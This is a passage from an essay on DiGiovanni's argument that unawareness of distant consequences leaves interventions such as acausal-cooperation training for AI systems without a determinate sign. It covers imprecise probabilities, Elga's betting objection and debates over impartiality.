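A more radical view is that we can't justifiably assign the net effect a sign. In *1. The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether efforts to improve the world might be neither positive, negative nor neutral once we give moral weight to all their consequences, however distant. The problem is unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences haven't occurred to us in any detail.

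The argument is that consequences we haven't thought of may dominate an intervention's total effect. Our evidence about them is too weak to justify a single estimate, so we should use a range. If the range includes both good and bad totals, we have no impartial reason to prefer the intervention to its alternative, or the reverse.

The break-even sum illustrates this. Suppose we know only that training in acausal cooperation would leave follow-through somewhere between 50% and 95%. The change in executed threats could then be anywhere from a 30% fall to a 33% rise. If nothing favors one part of that range, we can't say whether the training is better or worse than doing nothing. We also can't say the two are equally good. If they were, training that prevented one more executed threat would be better than doing nothing, but its range would still include both a fall and a rise, so we still couldn't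 say it was better.

Research on threats has already turned up surprises, such as the flaw in the proposed solution to commitment races and the worry that surrogate goals encourage larger demands. So there may well be more considerations like these that nobody has found.

Promoting competence rather than particular views doesn't avoid the problem. DiGiovanni thinks spreading wisdom or knowledge broadly can be quite bad if it strengthens actors whose goals conflict with yours. Wisdom and cooperation have often improved human societies, but those societies are a poor guide to a period of rapid AI progress and space settlement.

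DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of unforeseen effects is no reason to think they balance exactly. This is a response to the view that unforeseen good and bad consequences should cancel out, leaving only those we can foresee. Each new consequence we discover should also change what we expect from those we haven't discovered.

Some philosophers, including Adam Elga, object to using ranges of probabilities at all. Suppose you think the probability that acausal cooperation reduces the risk is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Someone offers you two bets. One wins $15 if it reduces the risk and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Each bet looks good at one end of your range and bad at the other, so you might turn both down. But taking both would have earned you $5 for certain. This is a problem for the view that ranges are enough to guide decisions. But it doesn't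 establish which precise probability to use, so two people could each adopt one and still disagree about whether acausal cooperation raises or lowers the risk.

Another objection is that people make many decisions without foreseeing everything, and there is no clear line between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this difficulty but thinks we understand too little about how to promote the good of everyone, everywhere, to trust a best guess about it. That is plausible for claims about what distant civilizations will do in response to ECL. It is less obvious for whether a particular kind of training makes an AI punish refusals more often, because researchers can test that. But the test results would settle only part of the total effect.

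Critics also question what impartiality requires. It could mean weighing everyone's interests equally among the consequences we can foresee and taking no view on the rest. By that standard, one intervention can be good on net and another bad, and removing spite does better than promoting ECL because it depends less on guesses about agents nobody has observed.

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, it doesn't favor leaving AIs alone, since that also has consequences we haven't thought of. Developers have to train their systems somehow, and they could still refuse to build an AI that enjoys hurting others. They can base that refusal on a rule against creating such an agent, without adding up consequences across the universe.
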